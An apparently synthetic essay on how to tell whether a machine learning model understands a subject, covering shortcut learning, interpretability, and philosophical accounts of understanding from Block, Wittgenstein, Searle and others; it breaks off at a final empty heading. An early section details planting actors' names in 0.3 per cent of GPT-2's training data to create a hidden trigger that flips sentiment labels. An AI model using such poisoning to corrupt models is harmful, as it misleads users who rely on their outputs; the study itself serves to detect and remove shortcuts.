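# Assessing whether a machine learning model understands, beyond the correctness of its outputs

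## Why correct answers do not settle whether a model understands

A machine learning model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by starting from random values, running the model on examples, measuring the error and adjusting each weight slightly to reduce the error, many thousands of times over. Most current models are neural networks, which compute in layers, with each layer using the numbers from the previous layer to produce new ones. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations, which are the numbers a network computes while processing an input, differ from input to input.

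Developers mostly judge a model by its answers. They hold back some of their examples as test data, train the model on the rest, and count how many test cases it gets right. A model that had only memorised its training examples would fail on new ones, so a high test score is good evidence that the model has learned some regularity that the old and new examples share. But the score does not show which regularity the model has learned, and we need to know that to judge whether it understands a subject, in the sense of grasping how the parts of that subject connect.

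### Film reviews and actors' names

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a wrong regularity in a model's training data, so they knew of it in advance. They trained GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, to label film reviews as positive or negative. The training set held 24,862 reviews, each cut down to about two sentences. They inserted actors' names into 0.3 per cent of the set, which they give as 72 reviews, so that one name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They chose the actors arbitrarily, and one pair was Tom Hanks and Nicolas Cage.

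The test used roughly 10,000 other reviews, each in three versions that differed only in the actor's name. The figures are averages over four trained models.

| Share labelled correctly | Name planted in positive reviews | Original name | Name planted in negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Negative reviews | 33% | 70% | 87% |

The model is right 77 per cent of the time with the original names. Replacing the name with one that clashes with the review lowers the average to about 44 per cent, worse than tossing a coin. When the name agrees with the review, accuracy rises to about 92 per cent. A developer whose test reviews happened to contain the same association would have seen that higher figure and concluded that the model was very good at telling praise from criticism.

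A small share of planted data is enough to produce the effect. When Eshuijs and colleagues raised that share to 1 per cent, their four models correctly classified only 1 to 7 per cent of the negative reviews that mentioned the "good" actor. The association need not be perfect either. When a name appeared in only 0.1 per cent of the data, and with its usual label only 80 per cent of the time, the model was still about 4 points less accurate on reviews that clashed with the association.

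### Inside a transformer

Swapping names shows that the name matters, but the researchers had to look inside GPT-2 to find out how the name affected the verdict. GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through the model's layers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running list the residual stream. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, compare it to the table in a jury room where a new panel of jurors arrives every morning, reads the notes that earlier panels left, and leaves its own.

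Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions in the text: for each token it computes how much weight to give to each token up to that point, and brings over a transformed version of what it finds there. A multilayer perceptron layer, or MLP layer, works on one position at a time, and researchers often liken it to a dictionary that adds stored associations to whatever it looks up. If $x^l$ is the stream on entering layer $l$, $a^l$ the sum of what the attention heads add and $m^l$ what the MLP layer adds, then, leaving out some technical steps,

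$$x^{l+1} = x^l + a^l + m^l.$$

After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores give the probabilities for the next token. In the film-review model, only the scores for the labels "A" (negative) and "B" (positive) counted.

A common working hypothesis is that a feature, a network's internal representation of some entity or property, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and is active to the extent that the current activations point that way. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses the best-known example, a direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages, under indirect descriptions, and in pictures. Networks seem to hold far more features than their activations have dimensions,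 which is possible because a space with many dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are nearly at right angles. This is called superposition. As a result, features overlap and can interfere, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Finding the directions therefore takes special tools, such as sparse autoencoders.

A probe, a small separate model that reads a fact off the activations, can show only that the information is present, and a network may contain information that it never uses. To show that a feature or a circuit (a set of components that together carry out one procedure) affects the output, researchers deliberately change an internal state and check whether the output changes as they predicted. Two such interventions are ablation, which removes a component, and steering, which strengthens or weakens a feature. When Anthropic's researchers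 forced the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was the bridge.

Eshuijs and colleagues used a third kind of intervention, patching. They ran the model on a positive review containing the "bad" actor, ran it again with a neutral name of the same length, and copied the activations of one component at a time from the second run into the first. Only a few attention heads in the last layers had much direct effect on the classification, mainly head 2 of layer 11. These heads attended unusually strongly to the tokens of the planted name and shifted the activations at the final position towards one label. They relied on MLP layers, above all the first, which had added to the name's representation what the model had learned to associate with it in training. The circuit therefore runs from the name to a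 label and bypasses what the reviewer wrote about the film.

Two checks support this account, though imperfectly. First, the researchers gave the model reviews with a neutral name and inserted only this circuit's activations from the run with the "bad" name. This reproduced 57 per cent of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69 per cent of its effect on negative ones, so a good part of the effect comes from outside the circuit. Then they ablated the heads. The average accuracy loss from a clashing name shrank from 30 points to 6, while accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point. The heads evidently carried the shortcut and little else. However, the researchers warn that later heads can sometimes compensate for ablated ones, and they studied only one kind of cue.

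### Shortcuts in larger models

*MedQA-MM* (2026), an audit of medical picture questions, notes that a benchmark "records a correct answer, not the route that produced it". The model may have relied on a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no stable connection with what the question asks. Shortcuts cause the most errors out of distribution, that is, on inputs that differ in kind from the training data, because there the cue no longer predicts the answer. Ordinary test data seldom reveal shortcuts because they usually come from the same source as the training data and contain the same cues.

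The same problem appears in large, recent models, and on benchmarks where nobody planted cues. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models from the preceding months, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six widely used benchmarks of questions about images and videos, but with the images withheld. The models kept on average 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy, and they often described in confident detail scans and photographs they had not been shown. The team also trained a text-only model with 3 billion weights, very small by current standards, on the public part of a chest X-ray benchmark with the X-rays removed. On the held-out questions it beat all the leading models they compared it with, and it beat the radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. These questions were new to the model, so it had not memorised the answers but had generalised from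 the wording of questions and the habits of the people who wrote them.

A model that can score well without images does not necessarily ignore them when it has them. Its success without them may also come from background knowledge that legitimately narrows the options, rather than from a shortcut. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, correctly answered 52.3 per cent of the multiple-choice questions in a broad academic benchmark without the images. Training a small model on that benchmark's text alone taught it very little, which suggests that GPT-4o relied more on knowledge than on patterns in the test. On two benchmarks built from templates, the same training raised the score of a model without images by 17.9 and 13.1 points, so those tests plainly did contain such patterns.

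Another kind of evidence comes from small changes to a prompt that should not affect the answer. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025) evaluates six leading models on six medical benchmarks and finds that models changed their answers after trivial changes to the prompt. Newer models with higher scores were not reliably less brittle.

Queloz and Beckmann explain why this matters to someone who has to act on a model's answer. In their example, a doctor with a puzzling patient has a model's proposed diagnosis and knows that the model scores 95 per cent on a diagnostic benchmark. The model could reach that score while relying heavily on shortcuts. The doctor could ask how it did on similar cases, but which cases are relevantly similar depends on what disease the patient has, which is what she is trying to find out. A track record can support trust in a new case only if whatever produced the earlier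 successes also produces the new answer.

### Block's lookup-table machine

Better tests, such as the version of the film-review test with swapped names, do help, but only up to a limit. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that shows this limit in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). In Alan Turing's test, a judge converses by typing and tries to tell a machine from a person. Block attacked the view, based on a refined form of this test, that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone types.

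Block describes a machine that holds an hour-long conversation by looking up its replies. English has finitely many words, so the number of strings of sentences that someone could type in an hour is enormous but finite. A large team of programmers goes through these strings and keeps every one that reads as a conversation in which one party responds sensibly, perhaps by asking each time what a particular aunt would have said. The machine stores the strings they keep. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge then types C, it finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, prints the fourth sentence of one of them, and continues this way until the hour is over. Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that any wit in the conversation belongs to the programmers.

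Cleverer questions would not expose the table, because it already contains a sensible reply to everything that fits into the hour, including questions the judge never asks. A longer test would not expose it either, because the programmers could make a longer table. For any test of fixed length, some table would pass, so a pass alone never rules out that the replies came from a table. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, though that processing need not resemble ours. In his view, Martians who talked and traded with us would still be intelligent even if their minds worked on other principles. He claimed only that at least one way of producing the right replies does not count as intelligent.

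The obvious objection to Block's table is its size. Block calculates that if there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation takes a hundred of them, the table needs $(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$ strings, more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, points out that because the table is finite, nothing in the theory of what computers can compute in principle rules out a machine that passes Turing's test. But the table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, so the interesting question is whether a program could pass with resources that grow much more slowly.

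The size argument is the best answer to Block where real systems are concerned. A model that fits in a data centre and converses sensibly for an hour on any topic cannot be his table, so we can infer something about how it works inside from its behaviour and size together. But an appeal to size already relies on more than behaviour, as Block pointed out when he considered a definition of intelligence that excluded exponential search. The argument also rules out only the complete table. The model could still be using a mixture of stored common cases and serviceable tricks, a possibility that Block also considered and that the film-review model shows on a small scale.

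The journal article *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes Block's conclusion. It argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. If that is right, Block has not shown that intelligence depends on inner workings. But this helps an examiner only if the revealing behaviour appears during the test, and Block stipulated that every reply in the test would be sensible.

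Some critics of language models think that these models approximate Block's machine because they are trained only to predict the next token and so, supposedly, only match statistics of word sequences. Beckmann and Queloz object that we can infer little from the training task about how a network performs it. They argue that a single model contains mechanisms of very different quality, from verbatim recall of training text to procedures that capture a general rule, and that we have to find out which of them produces a given answer.

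### Two networks that draw one image

Block's machine is hypothetical, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two real networks whose outputs are practically all the same but which differ greatly inside. Each network draws a picture of a skull. It takes the coordinates of one pixel and that pixel's distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel in the grid produces the image, so the image records every answer the network can give at that resolution.

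The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Visitors chose their favourites from fifteen images, and the program mutated the networks that drew them to make the next generation. They arrived at the skull without setting out to breed one. Left-right symmetry appeared early in its ancestry, and later generations built on it. To make the second network, the researchers rewrote the first as a standard layered network that performed the same computation, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it on the finished image with stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of gradually adjusting weights to reduce error. After 100,000 steps, it drew what looks like the same skull.

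Each neuron also computes one number per pixel, so the researchers could display its activity as an image. In the bred network, the symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the intermediate images are a patchwork of fine, irregular patterns, and the two halves of the skull do not match until the output layer.

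Then the team varied single weights and redrew the picture each time. In the bred network, one weight opened and closed the mouth. Another made the skull wink, which broke the symmetry in an orderly way. Varying single weights in the trained network produced smears and distortions that broke the symmetry and corresponded to nothing in particular. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because the network builds one regularity several times in separate pieces, and entangled because those pieces interfere with things that ought to be independent. Networks that draw a butterfly and an apple gave similar results. For example, a single weight in the bred apple network swings the stem.

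Neurons are only one of many possible sets of axes for describing activations, so the trained network might be just as orderly as the bred one when viewed along different axes. The researchers checked this in two ways. They redrew the activations along their main directions of variation, which made the picture slightly tidier, but nowhere near as tidy as the bred network. They also changed weights along random directions, a test that does not depend on the choice of axes, and the contrast between the networks remained intact.

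The comparison proves only that two networks can give identical answers on every input and still be organised differently inside. No user could tell them apart while both stay unchanged, but they behave differently once something changes, for instance when further training has to build on what they have already learned. Whether large language models are disorganised in the same way is a hypothesis, and the paper presents it as one. Three small image-generating networks, judged largely by eye, are weak evidence for it. The paper's own example from language models shows how hard the question is to settle from outputs alone. GPT-3, from 2020, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in three trials out of three, but got the same sum wrong in all three trials with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, which could mean that it had learned one procedure for all objects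 or only that it had had enough practice with sums about birds.

The disorder also doesn't seem to be an unavoidable result of gradient descent. In *Are UFOs Real?*, a follow-up that shares two authors with the original, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) added a second network that tries to compress and reconstruct the first one's activations, and penalised the first network whenever the reconstruction was poor. Regular patterns compress better than irregular ones, so the penalty favoured them. A network trained this way drew nearly the same butterfly with visibly more regular internal patterns.

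### Understanding in a model and understanding of a model

The literature on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks, uses "understanding" in two senses. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. That gap concerns people's understanding of the model. Whether the model understands film reviews, medicine or addition is a separate question, and the two can have opposite answers. Block's machine understands nothing, though anyone can fully understand it in five minutes. Eshuijs and colleagues came to understand a good part of their classifier and found a shortcut there. A network might also have a well-organised grasp of some subject in a form that nobody has yet deciphered. Beckmann and Queloz set aside a further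 question, whether scientists can come to understand the world with the help of such models, and note that the answer depends partly on how much the models themselves understand.

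## Understanding as a grasp of connections

To say whether a model understands medicine or addition, we need an account of understanding. Most philosophical accounts begin by separating it from knowledge. A person can know that it is raining by looking out of the window, but to understand why it is raining, they must see how the rain is connected to things like clouds and temperature. The contrast is old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), several scholars think that "understanding" translates *episteme*, a central term in Plato and Aristotle, better than the usual "knowledge", because a person with *episteme* has a systematic grasp of a subject and doesn't just know many truths about it.

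Modern accounts disagree about what understanding adds to knowing a set of truths, and a simple example illustrates the disagreements. Suppose that all the sockets in Ann and Ben's kitchen are on one circuit, whose breaker cuts the power when the appliances draw more than 3,600 watts in total. The kettle draws 2,500 watts, the heater 2,000 and the toaster 800, so the kettle and heater together trip the breaker, but the toaster can run with either of them. Ann knows nothing about watts, but she keeps a correct list on the fridge of which appliances can run together. Ben knows the three wattages, the limit, and that the loads add up. If a guest asks which appliances can run together, Ann and Ben give the same answers.

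### Connections, in the mind or in the world

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein wrote that a "perspicuous representation" produces "just that understanding which consists in 'seeing connexions'". He was writing about philosophical confusion. He thought it arises because we lack a clear view of how we use our words, and that finding or inventing intermediate cases helps us see how the uses relate. Beckmann and Queloz cite the remark for the more general idea that understanding any subject means grasping how its parts relate. That stretches the passage, and later in the book Wittgenstein attacks a picture of understanding that interpretability researchers may find tempting.

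Some recent epistemologists defend the general idea. Jonathan Kvanvig holds that to understand is "to grasp explanatory and conceptual connections between various pieces of information", and Wayne Riggs also stresses how the pieces cohere. By this standard Ben understands the breaker and Ann doesn't. If Ann loses part of her list, she can seldom work out the missing entries from the rest, whereas Ben can work out any entry from the others he knows.

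Kvanvig and Riggs locate the connections among the contents of a person's beliefs. Stephen Grimm locates them in the world, as relations of dependence. For example, whether the breaker trips depends on the total load, regardless of what anyone believes. Suppose Ben thought that the appliances share a store of electricity that refills every few minutes. His beliefs might cohere, but he would not grasp what the breaker's tripping depends on. Kvanvig can exclude this case too, because he also requires the information to be true. Catherine Elgin is more lenient about truth. On her view, if Ben pictures current as water in a pipe, that picture can contribute to his understanding even though it is false.

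These philosophers disagree more sharply about luck. Suppose a misprinted manual gives the wrong wattages, and Ben misreads each one in a way that happens to correct it. On Kvanvig's view, Ben can still understand the breaker, because understanding depends on how he combines the information he ends up with. Duncan Pritchard objects that understanding has to come from a reliable source or method, though he would accept a case where Ben happened to pick a good manual from a shelf of bad ones. If Kvanvig is right about luck, the organisation of a trained network may be enough to settle whether it understands, while Pritchard's condition would make its training relevant as well.

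None of these accounts equates understanding with a feeling. Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, distrusted the notion of understanding because a bad explanation can satisfy people as well as a good one. Henk de Regt later answered that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they understand how a bicycle's pedals drive it forward when they don't. A fluent, confident explanation is therefore weak evidence of understanding, whether it comes from a model or a person.

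### Understanding as a set of abilities

Suppose a child asks why the lights went out, and her uncle correctly tells her that the kettle and the heater were both on. She believes him, but Alison Hills would say that this true belief is not enough for her to understand why the lights went out. On Hills's account, someone who understands why something is so grasps the connection between it and its reason well enough to explain it themselves, draw conclusions from it and do the same in similar cases. The child would have to see, for example, that switching off the heater before turning on the kettle would have kept the lights on.

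Ann and Ben differ in the same way on new cases. If a visitor brings a hair dryer that draws 1,500 watts, Ben can tell from its label that it will run with the heater or the toaster, but not with the kettle. Ann has to test it with every combination on her list. According to Grimm, understanding should bring such abilities because grasping a structure of dependences requires being able to anticipate how a change in one part would alter the others, not merely agreeing that the structure exists.

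Two critics doubt that abilities distinguish understanding from knowledge. Emily Sullivan points out that even knowing that a traffic light is red takes an ability, since the knower's belief has to change when the light does. Kareem Khalifa calls the abilities involved in understanding "especially unspecial", because ordinary scientific testing of explanations already uses them. Grimm also argues that one person can sometimes pass understanding to another in a single sentence. When a late colleague says "traffic", we understand why they are late because we already have the background needed to make sense of the word. A niece who knew about overloaded circuits would understand just as much from Ben's answer. So the critics and Hills may agree about what the niece can do but disagree about whether that ability goes beyond knowledge.

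### Fewer assumptions and shorter descriptions

Michael Friedman proposed in 1974 that science increases our understanding by reducing the number of independent assumptions we have to accept. Ann's three appliances allow eight combinations, counting the one with everything off, so she accepts eight separate facts. Ben accepts three wattages, a limit and a rule. With ten appliances, Ann would have to accept 1,024 facts, while Ben would need only ten wattages, the limit and the rule. Philip Kitcher criticised Friedman's theory and argued instead that we understand more when we can derive many results with the same few patterns of reasoning. Ben always adds the loads and compares the total with the limit, and he could do the same in a neighbour's kitchen.

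Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, refines this idea with Ioannis Votsis's view that the parts of a unified hypothesis support one another. When Ben sees the hair dryer and kettle trip the breaker together, he learns something about the hair dryer's wattage that bears on every other combination. An observation on Ann's list gives little support to any other entry, and Votsis calls a bare conjunction of this kind "monstrous".

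However, a person can grasp a cause without unifying anything, as the niece does when she learns that the kettle and heater cut the power. A person can also unify cases without grasping their cause. If the hall lamp always dimmed just before the breaker tripped, a single rule about the lamp would predict every trip, but dimming the lamp by hand would not cut the power. Causal accounts of understanding, such as James Woodward's, require a grasp of what would happen under such an intervention.

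Under the definition in Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression*, one person understands something better than another, in a given context, to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation. Wilkenfeld calls this small representation a kernel, and the person also needs a process for unpacking it. For instance, a person can remember a long string that alternates between 0 and 1 by remembering only the first digit and the rule.

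Wilkenfeld's main example is a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire logic proof to save time in an exam. If he had forgotten one step in the middle, he would have been lost. A trained logician remembers much less of the proof but can rebuild it from the rules and general methods. Wilkenfeld also considers an explanation that seems to involve no compression. A six-year-old knows that her father is late because a meeting ran long. Wilkenfeld replies that she may have some understanding, but her mother, who has sat in such meetings, can generate more from the same fact and so understands better.

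A harder objection is that some compression seems unhelpful. A computer could shorten a proof by exploiting runs of repeated symbols without teaching anyone any logic. Wilkenfeld answers that the account concerns persons, who don't usually find that sort of compression useful. This protects the definition but means it can't simply be carried over to machines, because networks may benefit from exactly the kinds of compression that people don't find useful. Applying the account to networks therefore requires a criterion other than usefulness to people for deciding which compressions count.

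*Compressing Graphs* combines the accounts, proposing that what a person grasps in understanding has the form of a graph, a set of points joined by links, which the mind can compress. Queloz and Beckmann instead use the accounts to list questions that a doctor might ask about a model's diagnosis: whether it depends on what makes a difference to the disease, whether it survives irrelevant changes to the case, whether it fits the model's output on the likely course and treatment, and whether the model has found a rule behind its cases. If a sceptic objects that models only match patterns, the doctor must still ask which kinds of pattern-matching to trust. Queloz and Beckmann think any useful answer brings back the concept of understanding under another name.

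### Three tiers in a language model

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three tiers of understanding that a language model might have, each with its own kind of internal organisation. In the first tier, conceptual understanding, the model connects the different ways one thing can appear. For example, a feature for eyes responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in a typed smiley, and to code that draws eyes. A good feature must also be specific. If the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responded as strongly to every famous landmark, it would be a feature for landmarks in general.

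The second tier, state-of-the-world understanding, connects concepts into facts. In Beckmann and Queloz's idealised description, when the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge is active, an MLP layer multiplies it by fixed weights and adds directions such as "in San Francisco" and "opened in 1937" to the residual stream. The layer can also weaken a direction, such as the one for Los Angeles, to help represent that the bridge isn't there. In a real model, the weights that store a fact are spread over many neurons, but interventions have confirmed that MLP layers do much of this recall. Such facts are static. A model shows dynamic understanding if it updates an internal picture as a situation changes, as Ben does when he tracks which appliances are on.

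On the third tier, principled understanding, the model connects facts under a rule and no longer needs to store them separately. The evidence for this tier comes from circuits. The induction head, which lets a model complete a repeated sequence, is a simple example of a general procedure, but Beckmann and Queloz note that its circuit connects no facts about the world, so it is not yet principled understanding. To see how it works, suppose a text contains "Michael Jordan" and later "Michael" again. One attention head has marked "Jordan" as the token that came after "Michael". At the second "Michael", a later head attends to the token with that mark and raises the score of "Jordan". The same two steps work for random tokens that the model has never seen together. Beckmann and Queloz's main example of the third tier is a small network that learned a rule for clock arithmetic.

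The second tier is the loosest use of the word "understanding". The philosophers above introduced the notion to distinguish grasping how things are connected from storing facts, and static recall looks much more like storing facts. Ann's list connects "kettle and heater" with "trips" and seems to qualify. Dynamic understanding fits the word better, because a model that updates a whole situation has to keep its parts consistent with one another.

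### Freeborn's four conditions

Freeborn offers a stricter definition, meant to cover people and machines alike. A system understands a property of some target to the extent that it meets four conditions:

1. Part of the system works as an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
2. That model systematically tracks the property without memorising it.
3. Bridge principles connect the terms of the model with those of the target.
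4. The system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

"Adequate" means good enough for the purpose. Ben's rule ignores that a real breaker tolerates a slight overload for a while, but it works well enough in his kitchen. To track the property structurally, the model has to preserve the relations that matter. In Ben's model, adding numbers corresponds to switching on appliances. Bridge principles are the stable links that make his numbers represent things in the kitchen, such as the label where he reads an appliance's wattage. In a neural network, they include the steps that turn a situation into input numbers and those that turn output numbers into a prediction.

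To say what memorising is, Freeborn uses description length, the number of bits in the shortest encoding of something. Let $L(D)$ be the length of the data listed outright, $L(H)$ the length of a hypothesis, and $L(D \mid H)$ what is still needed to specify the data once the hypothesis is given. The hypothesis compresses the data only if

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H) < L(D).$$

The kitchen with ten appliances has 1,024 combinations. If they come in a fixed order, Ann's list needs one bit for each, "trips" or "holds", so $L(D)$ is 1,024. Ben needs 12 bits for each of the ten wattages and 12 for the limit, because 12 bits can encode any whole number up to 4,095. If the instruction to add and compare takes another 100 bits, $L(H)$ is 232. If the rule gets eight combinations wrong, perhaps because of a loose plug, Ben can use 10 bits to give the number of exceptions and 10 to identify each one, so $L(D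 \mid H)$ is 90. His total is 322 bits, less than a third of Ann's.

An eleventh appliance would double Ann's list to 2,048 bits but add only 12 bits to Ben's hypothesis. This difference in growth matters most for Freeborn, because a memorising system gets longer with the number of examples rather than with the complexity of the regularity behind them. The saving also depends on having enough data. If Ann and Ben had tried only 100 combinations, a list of the results would take 100 bits, and the rule would not yet save any.

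Compression isn't sufficient, though. A shortcut can also be a short rule that fits the training data, like the hall lamp or the actor's name in the film reviews. Freeborn therefore adds a test of robustness. If $\omega$ is a situation, $\pi$ a change that should leave the property alone, and $\widehat{p}(S, \omega)$ the system's prediction, then

$$\widehat{p}(S, \omega) \approx \widehat{p}(S, \pi(\omega))$$

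should hold across the intended range of situations and changes. Painting the kettle red should not alter Ben's prediction. Swapping the actor's name in a film review was a change of exactly this kind, and the model failed. The test needs someone to decide which changes are irrelevant, and Freeborn accepts that this depends on the property of interest.

The fourth condition matters whenever researchers use a probe, because a network hasn't derived what the probe extracts from its activations unless the probe is part of the system people run.

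One of Freeborn's examples shows how hard this distinction is to maintain. A network with 4,481 parameters learned the values of a function at 262,144 points in space. The function equals zero exactly on the surface of a ring, and the network acquired a surface with the same single hole, though its training included no explicit information about holes. A separate program draws the surface, and a further step computes its topology to establish that there is a hole. Freeborn counts this procedure as part of the system that understands, but a footnote describes the drawing program as the investigator's tool. If the footnote is right, the network has a surface with a hole but never derives that the hole exists.

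### What makes an internal state a representation

These proposals all assume that something inside a network can stand for something outside it. Correlation alone can't establish this. Beckmann and Queloz point out that any model that efficiently predicts the products of a complex process will contain quantities that correlate with the variables in that process. They draw on recent philosophical work for stronger criteria.

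Yetman and Williams require that an internal state play a causal role in the relevant behaviour, and that the system use it in a way that explains its success. The two requirements need different evidence. The steered model's description of itself as the Golden Gate Bridge is evidence that the feature plays a causal role. But the description was wrong, so it doesn't by itself show that the feature explains the model's correct answers about the bridge. Evidence for that would be correct answers getting worse when the feature is removed, or changing appropriately when another feature replaces it.

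Another criterion is structural correspondence, in which relations among a system's internal states mirror relations among the things those states represent. Nicholas Shea, a philosopher of cognitive science, argues that such a correspondence counts only if the system uses it. An arrangement that looks like a map to an investigator but doesn't affect what the system does would not qualify.

A state that represents something must also be able to misrepresent it. If a state simply meant whatever caused it, it could never be wrong. Mollo and Millière argue that training provides a standard of correctness by selecting internal states for their effects, which gives them functions, much as natural selection gives the heart the function of pumping blood. A state whose function is to represent the bridge is then in error when something else activates it. Others hold that it is enough if outsiders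 can judge the system's use of a concept correct or incorrect, as people constantly do with language models.

These criteria are less demanding than they sound. Many circuit breakers contain a metal strip that bends as the current heats it and releases a latch. The bending varies with the load, causes the trip, explains why the breaker works and can misrepresent the load on a hot day. It arguably represents the load, yet nobody would say that a circuit breaker understands electricity. Meeting the criteria therefore shows at most that a network has representations it could use to understand. We need the accounts of connections, rules and abilities to specify how it must use them.

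### Wittgenstein and Ryle on inner processes

A different objection is that looking inside is the wrong way to find understanding. Wittgenstein imagines A writing down the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while B tries to find the law. B then says, "Now I can go on!" B may have thought of the formula $a_n = n^2 + n - 1$, noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or simply continued the series without thinking anything in particular.

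Wittgenstein argues that none of these events is the understanding, because the formula could occur to someone who didn't understand it. Discovering a hidden process that accompanied every case wouldn't help either, because we could still ask why that process should be the understanding. He makes the same point about a mental picture of a cube. With a suitable method of projection, the picture also fits a triangular prism, so it can't determine how to apply the word "cube". We could also apply a picture of the method in different ways. The circumstances justify B's remark, and how B goes on remains a criterion of whether B has understood.

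Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), used a regress argument to reach a related conclusion. If acting intelligently always required consulting a rule first, that consultation would also have to be done intelligently, which would require an earlier consultation, and so on forever. Knowing how to do something is therefore different from having a proposition in mind. Ben, for example, might recite his rule perfectly and still switch on the heater while the kettle boils.

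These arguments count against claiming that a network understands a formula because it contains a formula-like pattern. They have less force against research on circuits, because a circuit is part of what produces the model's applications of a formula, not a picture that someone must still apply. Wittgenstein himself discusses the idea that a state of a "mental apparatus", perhaps of the brain, explains what a person can do. He objects that calling it a state of the mind requires two criteria, one for how the apparatus is built and another for what it does.

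Interpretability researchers can check evidence from a model's internals against evidence from its behaviour. If a circuit seems to add two numbers, they can predict how the output should change when they alter the model's internal representation of one number. But they call it an adding circuit because of what the model does with it. They have reason to use both kinds of evidence, because Block's machine counts against relying on behaviour alone and Wittgenstein's examples against relying on an inner pattern alone.

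### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle's 1980 argument would apply even to a well-organised model. Searle imagines a man who speaks only English sitting in a room with a rule-book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man matches the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes back replies that make sense to Chinese speakers, but he understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program can never be enough for understanding, because a computer running one has nothing that the man lacks.

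A common response, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system of man, rules and paper, and the whole system understands Chinese, just as a person understands English although no single brain cell does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and apply them in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still wouldn't know what any of the characters meant. Defenders of the systems reply say that Searle's answer begs the question, because the man may now contain a process that understands Chinese even though he can't report it.

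Freeborn's definition is compatible with the systems reply, since it allows a system's understanding to be spread over several components. Wilkenfeld compares the student who memorised the proof to a logician inside the Chinese room, which suggests that the contents of the rule-book matter. A book that only paired questions with answers would be equivalent to Block's lookup table, while one that compressed the grammar and tracked who did what in a story would have the organisation that connection accounts require.

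Evidence of orderly circuits can't settle whether Searle or Freeborn is right, because Searle meant his argument to hold for any program, however well organised. He was asking how symbols come to mean anything to the system that handles them. Freeborn sets the general problem of meaning aside and assumes that a physical system, including an engineered one, can have states about the world because of what those states do. Searle agreed that some physical systems, such as brains, have meaningful states, but he denied that a program's role in producing behaviour could be enough to give its states meaning.

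### Contact with the world

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad restated the problem of meaning in a form that might be solvable. In his example, someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains each word in Chinese would pass from symbols to more symbols and never reach anything they stand for. Harnad proposed grounding some of the symbols in the ability to pick out things through the senses. Searle had already rejected a similar proposal, arguing that a camera attached to the Chinese room would only give the man inside more symbols.

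Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the worry to language models in 2020. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns the patterns in the messages that two stranded people exchange. It then impersonates one of them and manages small talk. But when the other person, facing a bear, asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected words with sticks or bears. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on linguistic form has no way to learn meaning, which relates that form to something outside language.

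The objection now applies less directly to many leading models, which train on images as well as text. Beckmann and Queloz also appeal to a philosophical tradition in which a concept's meaning lies largely in its connections with other concepts. Someone who doesn't link "bachelor" with "unmarried" and "man" hasn't grasped the word, and text is full of such links. A defender of text-only training can add that the people who wrote the text were in contact with the world, so its patterns partly reflect how the world is arranged.

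Still, structure alone doesn't determine what the structure is about. A lift that stops when its passengers' total weight exceeds a limit follows the same kind of rule as Ben's breaker. If a network contained only numbers, a sum and a limit, nothing would make it about watts rather than kilograms. It would lack what Freeborn calls bridge principles. These are fairly easy to specify for a network whose inputs are game moves or a shape's coordinates, which is why Freeborn starts with such cases and leaves language models for separate treatment. For a language model, one would first have to ask whether it understands the language, and then, with different evidence, whether that gives it any understanding of what people use the language to talk about.

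## A medical diagnosis traced inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

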